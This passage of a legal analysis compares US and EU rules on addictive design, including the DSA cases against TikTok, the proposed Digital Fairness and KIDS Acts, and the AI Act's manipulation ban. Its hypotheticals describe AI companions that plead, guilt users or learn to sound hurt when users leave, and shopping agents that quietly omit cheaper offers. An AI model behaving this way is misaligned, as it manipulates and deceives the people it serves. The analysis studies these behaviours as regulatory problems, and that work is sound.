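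The statute leaves the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The rules must prohibit practices that lead to compulsive use or impair users' autonomy or choice, and the attorney general must review them at least every two years. The proposed rules, published in August and described in Gravel & Shea's *Vermont Attorney General's Office Seeks Public Comments on Age-Appropriate Design Code Rules* (2026), would prohibit practices that create a "reasonably foreseeable heightened risk of harm", defined as a risk of hindering a minor's control over when and how they use the service. Examples in the proposal include designs that remove stopping cues. To decide whether a risk was foreseeable, the attorney general could consider a company's internal processes, its research and what was generally known in the industry.

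This proposal is broader than the duty of care, because a design can interfere with a child's control over when to use an app without disrupting sleep or school. CCIA told the attorney general in September that parts of the draft went beyond what the statute authorised. It also objected that the draft applied when a company "has reason to know" that a user is a minor, although the statute requires actual knowledge or a label from an age check. EPIC, a privacy group, wanted the rules to identify abusive design practices more specifically. The two groups disagreed about how strict the rules should be, but both wanted it to be clearer to companies what is forbidden.

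The attorney general then revised the draft. In November, CCIA welcomed a version that relied less on vague standards and applied only to known minors, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. CCIA still called the rules proposed, but NetChoice, which sued that month to block the act, says the attorney general published final rules in October, according to Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*. CCIA is probably right, since it was submitting comments on the revised text.

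### A daily streak under both tests

Suppose a language-learning app resets a user's streak to zero after a day without a lesson, and a longer streak multiplies the points earned in each lesson. The company makes its money from subscriptions and knows that 50,000 of its users are minors, all of whom have streaks. Of these 50,000, 49,000 finish their lessons within ten minutes a day, but 200 (0.4%) do lessons after 1 a.m. on most school nights to collect the extra points.

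Nebraska's first list already covered rewards for frequent visits, but the company was probably outside the act because it didn't sell data. The act now covers the company if it meets the size test, and the new list specifically includes streaks. The entry refers to a streak that "motivates or causes" more use, so whether the streak has that effect is a small question, but a company would struggle to argue that its streak motivates nobody. Because the app can teach Spanish without a streak, the feature is unnecessary and should be off by default for minors. A lawyer could work this out from a product description before launch.

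The same answer applies to all 50,000 minors, including those who learn more because the streak gets them to practise every day. It would also apply if the company made the design gentler by letting users miss two days a week and removing the points multiplier, because Nebraska would still treat the feature as a streak.

Under Vermont's duty of care, the 49,000 are using the app repetitively, but ten minutes of Spanish disrupts nothing and probably helps with learning, one of the activities the law protects. The 200 are losing sleep, but the state would have to show that the disruption is material, that it results from the app's design rather than from insomnia or worry about an exam, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that had seen the late-night figures would find the last point hard to dispute.

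The company can't be sure that 0.4% is too few to matter, because it owes the duty to each minor and the statute sets no minimum number of affected users. It could reduce its risk by ending the multiplier at 10 p.m., which would address the actual problem, but it would not know whether this was enough until a regulator or court decided. A law that lists features would give the company no reason to make this change. The August draft could make the streak unlawful for all 50,000, because losing the whole count after one missed day puts pressure on every user's choice of when to practise.

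Companies that guess wrong can face private lawsuits in Vermont, as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Prohibited Data and Design Practices* (2026) presents flexibility as an advantage, since companies can choose their own technology. In the same notice, the office concedes that it cannot reasonably estimate the total cost of compliance.

The outcome test works better when the product changes. Suppose the company replaces streaks with paired lessons, in which neither of two friends can continue until both have finished. The new feature has no streak, badge or reward, but it could be at least as hard to ignore, since stopping would let a friend down. Vermont's duty would apply to it from the day of the launch, while Nebraska would have to rely on the disputed general words or amend its list again.

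EPIC argues that the review every two years "future-proofs" Vermont's law. The review should help, but EPIC has also asked for the rules to name specific practices, and the more specifically they do so, the more they will resemble Nebraska's list. Two years is also a long time between updates to such a list, since Nebraska replaced its first one after less than seven months. A workable compromise would name the common features and keep an outcome test for the rest, provided that companies could defend themselves by showing they had looked for harm and acted on what they found.

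### Warnings and time limits in Minnesota and Virginia

Minnesota and Virginia chose remedies that don't require changes to the product's design. Minnesota's law, passed in 2025 with a starting date of 1 July 2026, requires social media platforms to show a mental-health warning each time someone opens them. The warning stays on the screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the risk and continues, and it must direct people to help such as a crisis line. The law covers adults as well as children and, unlike New York's labelling law, applies regardless of a platform's features.

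Virginia's law, also from 2025, limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent raises or lowers the limit. Platforms must use commercially reasonable methods to find out who is under 16, and asking for a date of birth in a neutral way can be enough. NetChoice challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, before its statutory starting date of 1 January 2026.

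Both laws avoid having to define an addictive feature, but they are imprecise in other ways. People who open an app thirty times a day will probably stop reading Minnesota's warning within a week. Virginia's limit restricts time directly, but it counts an hour of messages to a cousin the same as an hour of ranked clips, and it applies to each app separately, so a child with four apps gets four hours. Neither law would cover the language app unless its social functions made it a social media platform.

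### The federal bills

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the main federal proposal on the design of platforms for minors, combines a list with an outcome test. The 2025 Senate version defines a "design feature" as a component that encourages or increases minors' frequency of use, time spent or activity, which is almost the same general wording as in Nebraska's act. Its examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, badges, rewards for time spent, personalised design features, in-game purchases and appearance-altering filters.

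The definition determines which design features the bill's duty of care applies to. A platform would have to take reasonable care in creating and using those features to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors, including patterns of compulsive use. A streak would therefore be a design feature but not a violation in itself. If the bill covered the language app, its owner could defend itself by showing that it had monitored late-night use and responded sensibly. Vermont's wording doesn't clearly offer that defence.

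The House of Representatives left the duty of care out of the KIDS Act, which it passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. An unrelated EU proposal has the same name. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the House package restricts disappearing messages for minors, requires age verification for online pornography and includes a disclosure rule for chatbots. Supporters say it sets a minimum that states can exceed, but a bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

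Without the duty, a company has much less reason under federal law to examine whether its streaks or notifications harm children. Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal, who support the Senate's approach, urged the House to reject the package, partly because two very different bills would share the KOSA name. The Senate had passed its version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it never became law.

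In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design features and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Committee approval lets the full Senate consider a bill, but both chambers must pass identical text before it goes to the president. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

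## European platform and consumer law: from risk duties to a definition of addictive design

The European Commission has been acting against addictive design since 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which never uses the term. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which would both name addictive design explicitly. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must first agree on each text, and they can change any part of it.

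### The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the DSA bars online platforms from running an interface that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: making one answer more prominent than another when asking for a decision, asking repeatedly after the user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. All three interfere with a choice the platform has put to the user, so the article is a poor fit for an endless feed, which never asks the user to choose.

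The article also has a large exception for practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers. If a marketplace shows a fake countdown clock beside a pair of shoes, consumer law covers it and Article 25 doesn't, because the clock pushes shoppers to buy. If the marketplace also hides the button for refusing tracking, data-protection law covers that. Article 25 might still cover a social network that buries the setting for a chronological feed, since the user is neither buying anything nor consenting to the use of data.

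Even the buried setting is a doubtful example. Consumer law arguably covers it too if continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", and the Digital Fairness Act would confirm that it is. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, references to the old directive in other EU laws would become references to the new Act. The DSA's carve-out would then apply to whatever the new Act covers. Because the new Act contains a near copy of Article 25, the original article would seem to apply to little in platforms' dealings with consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal, of European Digital Rights (EDRi), asks legislators to clarify how the two laws fit together.

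### Duties towards minors and duties of the largest platforms

Article 28 applies to every online platform that minors can use, except micro and small enterprises. These platforms must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. An engineer can infer little from this phrase about what to build, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it. Galissaire mentions making accounts private by default and changing recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content.

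The guidelines come close to Nebraska's approach of listing features. They advise platforms to turn off, by default, features that contribute to excessive use by minors, such as streaks, disappearing content, read receipts, autoplay and push notifications. In its reply to a parliamentary resolution, the Commission said that they also cover safeguards on certain AI features and that it planned to evaluate the guidelines in 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). The guidelines don't bind platforms, so a company that leaves autoplay on for a 14-year-old can try to show that its other measures protect minors just as well.

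The DSA places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include risks to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can mean redesigning the service. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This option is similar to New York's default for minors, but it is available to both adults and children, and users have to select it themselves.

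The DSA links interface design to addiction in its preamble. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) quotes a passage on risks "from online interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. The passage makes it hard for a platform to argue that it can leave addiction out of its annual risk assessment, but it doesn't explain which interfaces stimulate addiction or how a platform would identify them.

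The Commission can prove a breach of these duties by showing that a platform's assessment was careless or its measures were too weak. It doesn't have to prove that a particular user lost control or that a design distorted a particular decision. These duties most resemble the one in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, where compliance also depends on how carefully a company has dealt with a foreseeable harm.

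### The cases against TikTok and Meta

One of the Commission's addictive-design cases under the DSA ended quickly. TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, rewarded users with points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, particularly for children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission made this promise binding in August.

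The case about TikTok's main app has taken much longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and announced its preliminary finding two years later. EUbusiness' *TikTok under EU pressure over addictive design that could harm children* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system.

According to the Commission, these features together constantly "reward" users with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode". This may lead to "compulsive use", as Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* reports. The Commission also says that TikTok disregarded measurable signs of compulsive use when it assessed the risk, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

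The Commission also found TikTok's existing protections inadequate because users can easily dismiss the screen-time prompts, and the parental controls require time and skill from parents. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings and said it would challenge them.

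The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the evidence consists of TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts. The internal data probably matters most, because outsiders can see that a feed has no end but not how many 13-year-olds are still watching at 2 a.m.

A preliminary finding is more like a set of charges than a verdict. TikTok can inspect the file and reply, and it can offer commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite. If the Commission's final decision is that TikTok broke the law, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Research Service reported that the investigation was still open in May 2026, and *Digital Fairness Act: divieti per social media e chatbot AI* (Colantuoni, 2026) described TikTok and Meta as still under investigation on 9 November.

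The Commission has reached a similar view of Meta's Facebook and Instagram. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, published by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), reports that the Commission has provisionally found three very large platforms in breach over addictive design. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's proceedings against Snapchat raise the same design question.

These cases show that a duty about risk lets the Commission assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking work together, and ask for a redesign that no legislature had thought to list. But 33 months after opening the main TikTok case, the Commission still hadn't reached a final decision. And a platform with 20 million users in the EU has no duty to assess systemic risks.

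### The KIDS Act: age limits and a ban on addictive design

The KIDS Act would set rules by age as well as by design. It would bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and set a minimum age of 15 for opening one. According to Smalley (2026), *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, children aged 13 or 14 could use social media only through "mini accounts" created by a parent within their own account. The services would have to limit these children's contacts and cap their screen time at an hour a day. For children under 13, providers would have to build a simple tool that lets a parent restrict a device to child-friendly video services.

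Like Virginia's one-hour limit, the cap avoids the need to define addictive design. A regulator can check whether a 13-year-old's session ended after 60 minutes without deciding whether anything about the app was addictive.

Article 9 addresses that problem by banning design "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The ban matters most for 15- to 17-year-olds, who could hold ordinary accounts without the hourly cap. It would also apply to mini accounts, since notifications can still interrupt homework even when use is limited to an hour a day.

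The two alternatives in Article 9 require different evidence. Suppose a video platform tests a new autoplay countdown and an internal memo gives the goal as "more late-night sessions among teens". The memo would be strong evidence of intent, even if the countdown had little effect. If the platform had introduced the same countdown for technical reasons, a regulator would need data showing that it was likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Article 9 therefore covers companies that try to keep children on their services, even if they fail, and companies that do so unintentionally.

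"Excessive" is harder to apply than "compulsive". Compulsive use involves some loss of control, and night-time use or repeated failed attempts to stop might be signs of it. Excessive use means more than a proper amount, and three hours a day could be too much for a 15-year-old with exams but harmless for the same child during the summer holidays. The Commission's 2025 consultation used people's own intentions as the baseline, but by that measure a teenager who intended to watch until 3 a.m. would not be using the service excessively.

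Two months before the proposal, the South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) identified infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender systems as the features at issue. The TikTok case involved the same four, so platforms have a fair idea of which features a regulator would examine first.

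Galissaire questions how much the KIDS Act would add, since the DSA already obliges platforms to protect minors and the Commission is putting another law on top of a dense set of rules. But Article 9 would introduce a prohibition on a subject now left mainly to guidelines and risk assessments, and it would apply to platforms well below the 45 million threshold. The proposal would also switch off AI chatbots for minors, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 6% of turnover.

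### Addictive features in the Digital Fairness Act

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would apply to adults too, and to many more kinds of business. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, video platforms, online shops, streaming services, booking sites and online games among the services the Act would cover.

According to Stanciuc, services must let users disable features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be foreseen to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal describes the outcome as "compulsive or excessive use", the same terms as in the KIDS Act, and names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as examples in the article. The definition therefore combines a purpose, a foreseeable effect and named features.

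The purpose alternative seems to match the one in the KIDS Act, but "reasonably foreseen" may reach further than "likely". In the Vermont example, 200 of the 50,000 minors using a language-learning app were doing lessons after 1 a.m. to keep up a streak. The company could argue that compulsive use was unlikely, because 99.6% of these users showed no sign of it. It would be much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result, especially after the company had seen the figures. The KIDS Act's design ban would also not cover the app unless it counted as a social media or video-sharing platform, whereas Article 17 could cover it and specifically mentions streaks.

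ITIF objects that no clinical evidence shows that such features cause addiction, and its complaint about books and television also applies to Article 17. The named examples partly address that complaint, because a book publisher has no feature like uninterrupted scrolling to switch off. But the general wording still leaves room for argument about features not on the list.

MLex's *EU’s digital fairness law could disproportionately hit media, trade groups say* (2026) reports that media trade groups asked the Commission to target services that pose a real risk, arguing that autoplay is not inherently harmful. They have a point about harm, since a viewer may want the next episode of a drama. But Article 17 would let broadcasters keep autoplay on if viewers can turn it off, which is a small burden even if autoplay is usually harmless.

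### What the proposals would ban, turn off or let users turn off

The remedy depends on the user's age and the feature. The Digital Fairness Act treats games more strictly than feeds. It bans paid loot boxes (virtual packages with random contents) for minors, along with mechanics that let players pay to win or progress. Article 14 requires in-game currencies bought with real money to be off by default for minors until a parent approves them.

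| Feature or practice | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted dark patterns | Ban | Ban |
| Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, on social media and video-sharing platforms | Ban under the KIDS Act | Off switch for the features that Article 17 covers |
| Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions on other services | Off switch | Off switch |
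| Paid loot boxes | Ban | Off switch and disclosure of the odds |
| Paying to win or progress in games | Ban | No ban |
| Paid virtual currencies | Off until a parent approves; traders must show prices in real money | Allowed; traders must show prices in real money |

Endless scrolling on a video platform could therefore be illegal for a 17-year-old but legal for an 18-year-old, provided users can turn it off. Consumer law often gives children more protection, so some difference is defensible. Such a large difference is harder to justify, because people don't gain much self-control overnight, and the Commission's own finding against TikTok concerned vulnerable adults as well as minors.

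The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the option in its impact assessment, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. She finds this hard to accept, and points out that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. That figure is limited evidence of public support because it excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer Commission consultations are not representative of the public.

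Her broader argument doesn't depend on the survey. Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. Suppose one in ten of the language app's users ever changes a setting, and the 200 late-night users behave like everyone else. If the app had to offer an off switch, 20 of them would turn the streak off and 180 would keep it. If the streak had to be off by default, only 20 would turn it on. In practice, the 200 might be especially fond of their streaks, which would make both rules less effective.

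A default-off rule inconveniences people who enjoy the feature and have no trouble with it. For streaks, they only have to tap once to turn the feature on, which seems acceptable. The inconvenience could be greater for a feature that defines a product, such as personalised recommendations on a video app, because a new user might see a dull list of clips and leave before finding the setting. The Commission could have made the milder features default-off and kept the off switch for recommendations. EDRi had asked for something close to this in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which called for features that reward users for spending time or money to be off by default. EDRi also wanted the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling.

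The number of switches could become a problem too. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, presented a study that used a 55-question checklist and found at least 40 addiction-promoting design elements on each of Instagram and TikTok. The checklist counts these elements but doesn't measure their effects on people. Still, if even half of them needed separate controls, few users would work through the menu. Article 17 would work much better with one prominent button that turned off everything the article covers.

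Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made it tedious to exercise the right to refuse. Article 29 of the proposal partly addresses this by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital chapter. A company that hid the switch under five menus would risk breaking that rule, and one that kept urging users to turn autoplay back on could fall under the blacklist. But as she notes, many dark patterns spread even though existing law already prohibited them, so the effect of the new rules would depend heavily on how actively regulators enforced them.

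She also asks whether an off switch can excuse a feature that manipulates users, a legal question the Parliament and Council ought to settle. The Act's general bans may already make such a feature unlawful, and a company should not be able to escape them by pointing to the switch. The switch is most sensibly read as a minimum duty for lawful features, and the Parliament and Council could add a sentence to the text to make this explicit.

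### Article 10 and the blacklist

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the wording follows Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface. The word "likely" also makes a breach easier to prove than under the DSA, since an authority wouldn't have to find anyone the interface had actually misled.

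The part about economic behaviour depends on what counts as a transactional decision. Under the current directive, a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Act would count continued use as such a decision. An authority could therefore identify a design, such as a feed that removes every stopping point, then show that it appreciably impairs the ability to decide, and finally that the average consumer would probably have stopped earlier without it.

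The last step is the difficult one. A platform could give half its users a feed with page breaks and compare how long each half stays. If people with page breaks left after 20 minutes and the others after 35, the design evidently affected behaviour. The platform would reply that the second group stayed longer because their feed was more convenient, so the authority would need more evidence, perhaps a survey of regret, to show that convenience was not the reason.

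The blacklist spares authorities this argument. Article 10 points to a new part of Annex I that contains practices which are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) revealed the list shortly before publication. Colantuoni gives the ten items in that draft:

- making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up;
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal;
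- wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative;
- making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity;
- repeatedly showing low-stock warnings during checkout;
- preselecting extra products or quantities;
- presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice;
- pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made;
- using confusing double negatives;
- sending misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user.

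Almost all of these practices concern a purchase or a contract, and only the fake notification is mainly meant to bring people back to an app. Domínguez de Olazábal asks why the Commission would ban these practices but hesitate over addictive features that are also manipulative. One answer is that autoplay has an honest use, unlike a fake message from a friend. This justifies treating the two differently, but it is a weaker defence of streaks, because much of a streak's effect comes from the threat of losing it.

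The Commission could add to the blacklist through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself and the Parliament or Council can block. This should be quicker than passing another bill, as Nebraska's legislature had to do to update its list of features, though it may not be fast. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the power is lawful, because EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, and deciding what to ban in all circumstances seems to be one. The Commission could reply that Article 10 already contains the essential rule and that the list only applies it.

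Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would broaden it to let the Commission update the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, since the Act would replace the law on unfair practices in physical shops as well. Moving the power into the Act's general clause would end the unequal treatment, but it would enlarge powers that, according to the blog, may go too far.

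### Who counts as vulnerable

The usual test in consumer law is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. A practice that would not sway an average consumer can still be unfair if it foreseeably affects a vulnerable group. The current directive recognises vulnerability from "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the new Act would refer to disability, age, credulity, or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

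Sibony and colleagues approve of the new wording because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high. She argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour and adapt to them.

Both assessments are right about part of the clause. A widower who starts using a chat app every night in the month after his wife's death had no obvious place on the old list unless he was also elderly or ill, but the new one almost certainly covers him. A nurse's exhaustion after a double shift would probably fail the gravity test, although an app that detected it from her typing could exploit it just as deliberately. The clause would work better if it depended more on whether the company had detected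 and used a weakness, and less on how severe the weakness was.

The Act's rules on personalisation are also narrower than the impact assessment's preferred option, which, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 omits that ban and instead restricts profiling-based advertising that is aimed at known minors or uses sensitive categories of data, such as health data. Article 13 restricts harmful personalised pricing when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, but traders don't have to gather extra data to find out.

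### AI agents that buy things

The Act also covers software that makes purchases for people. According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on the one in the EU's AI Act, whose ban on manipulation has a different threshold. Both a simple program that reorders coffee every month and an AI assistant that compares offers and signs contracts could therefore qualify.

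Under Articles 26 and 27, a trader that offers such a system would have to provide clear tools for setting its parameters. On first use, consumers would have to actively choose one of three levels of autonomy: confirming every contract, confirming only certain kinds, or letting the agent conclude contracts alone. A consumer who chose the second level might let an assistant buy printer ink for up to €40 without asking but want to approve anything more expensive. The trader would have to confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep, and the consumer could change it at any time. Whenever the agent asked for approval, it would have to give basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

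Christoph Busch, a legal scholar at the University of Osnabrück whose work the impact assessment cites, calls this the most innovative part of the proposal. Its information duty is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to serve the buyer while favouring someone else. An ordinary dark pattern, such as a bright button, is visible to the shopper, but an agent can leave the cheapest offer out of its search without the shopper seeing any sign of it.

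Requiring an active choice at first use is stricter than requiring an off switch for addictive features, because the agent has no default setting that the consumer could overlook. But these articles concern contracts, so if an assistant keeps someone talking for hours and the person buys nothing, the relevant provisions would be Article 17, which refers to certain AI interactions, and the general ban on manipulation.

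### Fines and timetable

National consumer authorities would still handle most cases, but the Commission could step in against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, links the fines to a separate enforcement reform. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 35 of the Digital Fairness Act sets the amount, while the Commission's investigative powers would come from a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which also needs approval.

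This is the main reason the Commission wants a regulation instead of another directive. A directive takes effect through 27 national laws, and the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

The difference in fines could be large. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which €400 million comes from three countries where it misled consumers. In coordinated cases, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned:

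minimum national ceiling = 4% × €400 million = €16 million

Commission ceiling = 6% × €10 billion = €600 million

Under Article 5, any breach of the Act's digital chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. Omitting an off switch would therefore be unlawful even without proof that it changed anyone's behaviour, which would make the duty to provide one much easier to enforce than the ban on material distortion.

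The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. Money that people lose to hidden charges is relatively easy to count, but valuing lost time requires deciding which hours people lost and which they enjoyed. The estimate therefore depends partly on the same distinction that Article 17 is meant to draw.

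The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the blog describes as short for a law that would require companies across the consumer internet to redesign their interfaces. That period has not begun, because the Act still needs the approval of the Parliament and the Council, as does the KIDS Act. Neither institution had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published the proposal in November 2026.

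## The AI Act's ban on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply to chatbots and other products that fall outside the Digital Services Act because they aren't online platforms. But they apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, a condition critics have attacked since the first draft.

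The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect, give the fullest official explanation of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

### The manipulation ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are true:

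1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
4. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
5. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
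6. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Commission treats the distorted behaviour, the impaired judgment and the changed decision as a single condition, so it counts four in total. It also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The first condition excludes some of what other laws call addictive design. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that ranks clips by predicted viewing time does this, but a simple streak counter that resets at midnight doesn't. Article 5 would therefore not cover the counter unless an AI system determined how it was used.

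The ban applies to providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, and to deployers, which use one professionally. If a start-up builds a companion on another company's general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to plead with users who try to leave, the start-up is responsible for that instruction. The Commission also expects the chatbot's provider to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude prohibited uses in its terms. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which would cover a laboratory study of the plea but not a trial on 10,000 ordinary users.

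### Techniques that nobody intended

The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice, which work outside conscious awareness. Manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The addition matters for chatbots because a user who reads "please don't go" is aware of the plea. The Act's preamble extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't resist.

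In the Commission's view, a system can use a manipulative technique even if no human intended it, although the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. This can happen, for instance, when the training data contained many examples of manipulation or when the system learned to game human feedback. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to sound hurt when they say goodbye.

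There is an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission is similarly lenient about chatbots that make up facts, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell a learned technique from an incidental one. Frequency would be a sensible guide. A chatbot that sounds hurt at one goodbye in 10,000 has probably produced an odd reply, but if it sounds hurt at every third goodbye and the company's own logs show this, the behaviour shouldn't count as incidental.

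A court might reject the Commission's reading. Under the same guidelines, authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A company could use that to argue that "purposefully" has its ordinary meaning. The Commission could reply that the article covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so legislators evidently didn't want to require intent. But that phrase describes the distortion, not the technique, which is what "purposefully" describes. This point could decide a case against a company whose AI companion is clingy as a by-product of training.

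### What counts as a distorted decision

The Commission borrows much of its account of material distortion from EU consumer law. An authority has to show only that the technique could change behaviour, not that it already has. The authority normally considers an average member of the group that the system targets, but if the system tailors its influence to each user, the authority can consider a specific person instead. This is useful with companions because a message that wouldn't affect the average user might strongly affect someone whose marriage has just ended.

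The decision doesn't have to involve a purchase, and the Commission includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed covering the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour, and the Commission's reading goes some way towards that. The final text still requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, which is hard to prove when the preference itself has changed. After several months, someone may sincerely prefer spending time with an AI companion to seeing friends. They stay home each evening because they want to, so an authority would have to show what they would have wanted if they had never used the product.

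### Where persuasion ends

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it up and refuse, whereas manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. Consent can make a difference, so a language course that uses subliminal cues isn't manipulative if it is open about them and learners freely choose to use it. Complying with data-protection and consumer law also counts in a company's favour, and common and legitimate practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves, according to the Act's preamble.

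Suppose a man tells his AI companion that he wants to be asleep by eleven. If the companion reminds him at 11:15, it is persuading him to do what he planned. If it says that it feels abandoned whenever he leaves, it is using guilt to keep him talking, and its maker may profit from the extra time. Telling him that he is talking to software would not necessarily excuse this, because the Commission accepts that deceptive techniques can sometimes distort behaviour despite such notices.

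Much of what chatbots say to people seems to fall between the Commission's descriptions of persuasion and manipulation. The Commission expects persuasion to include an explanation of the system's objectives and functioning. A chatbot that enthusiastically recommends running will rarely explain how training made it enthusiastic, but it would be absurd to call the recommendation manipulative for that reason alone. The harm condition will therefore often decide whether such replies are lawful.

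### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

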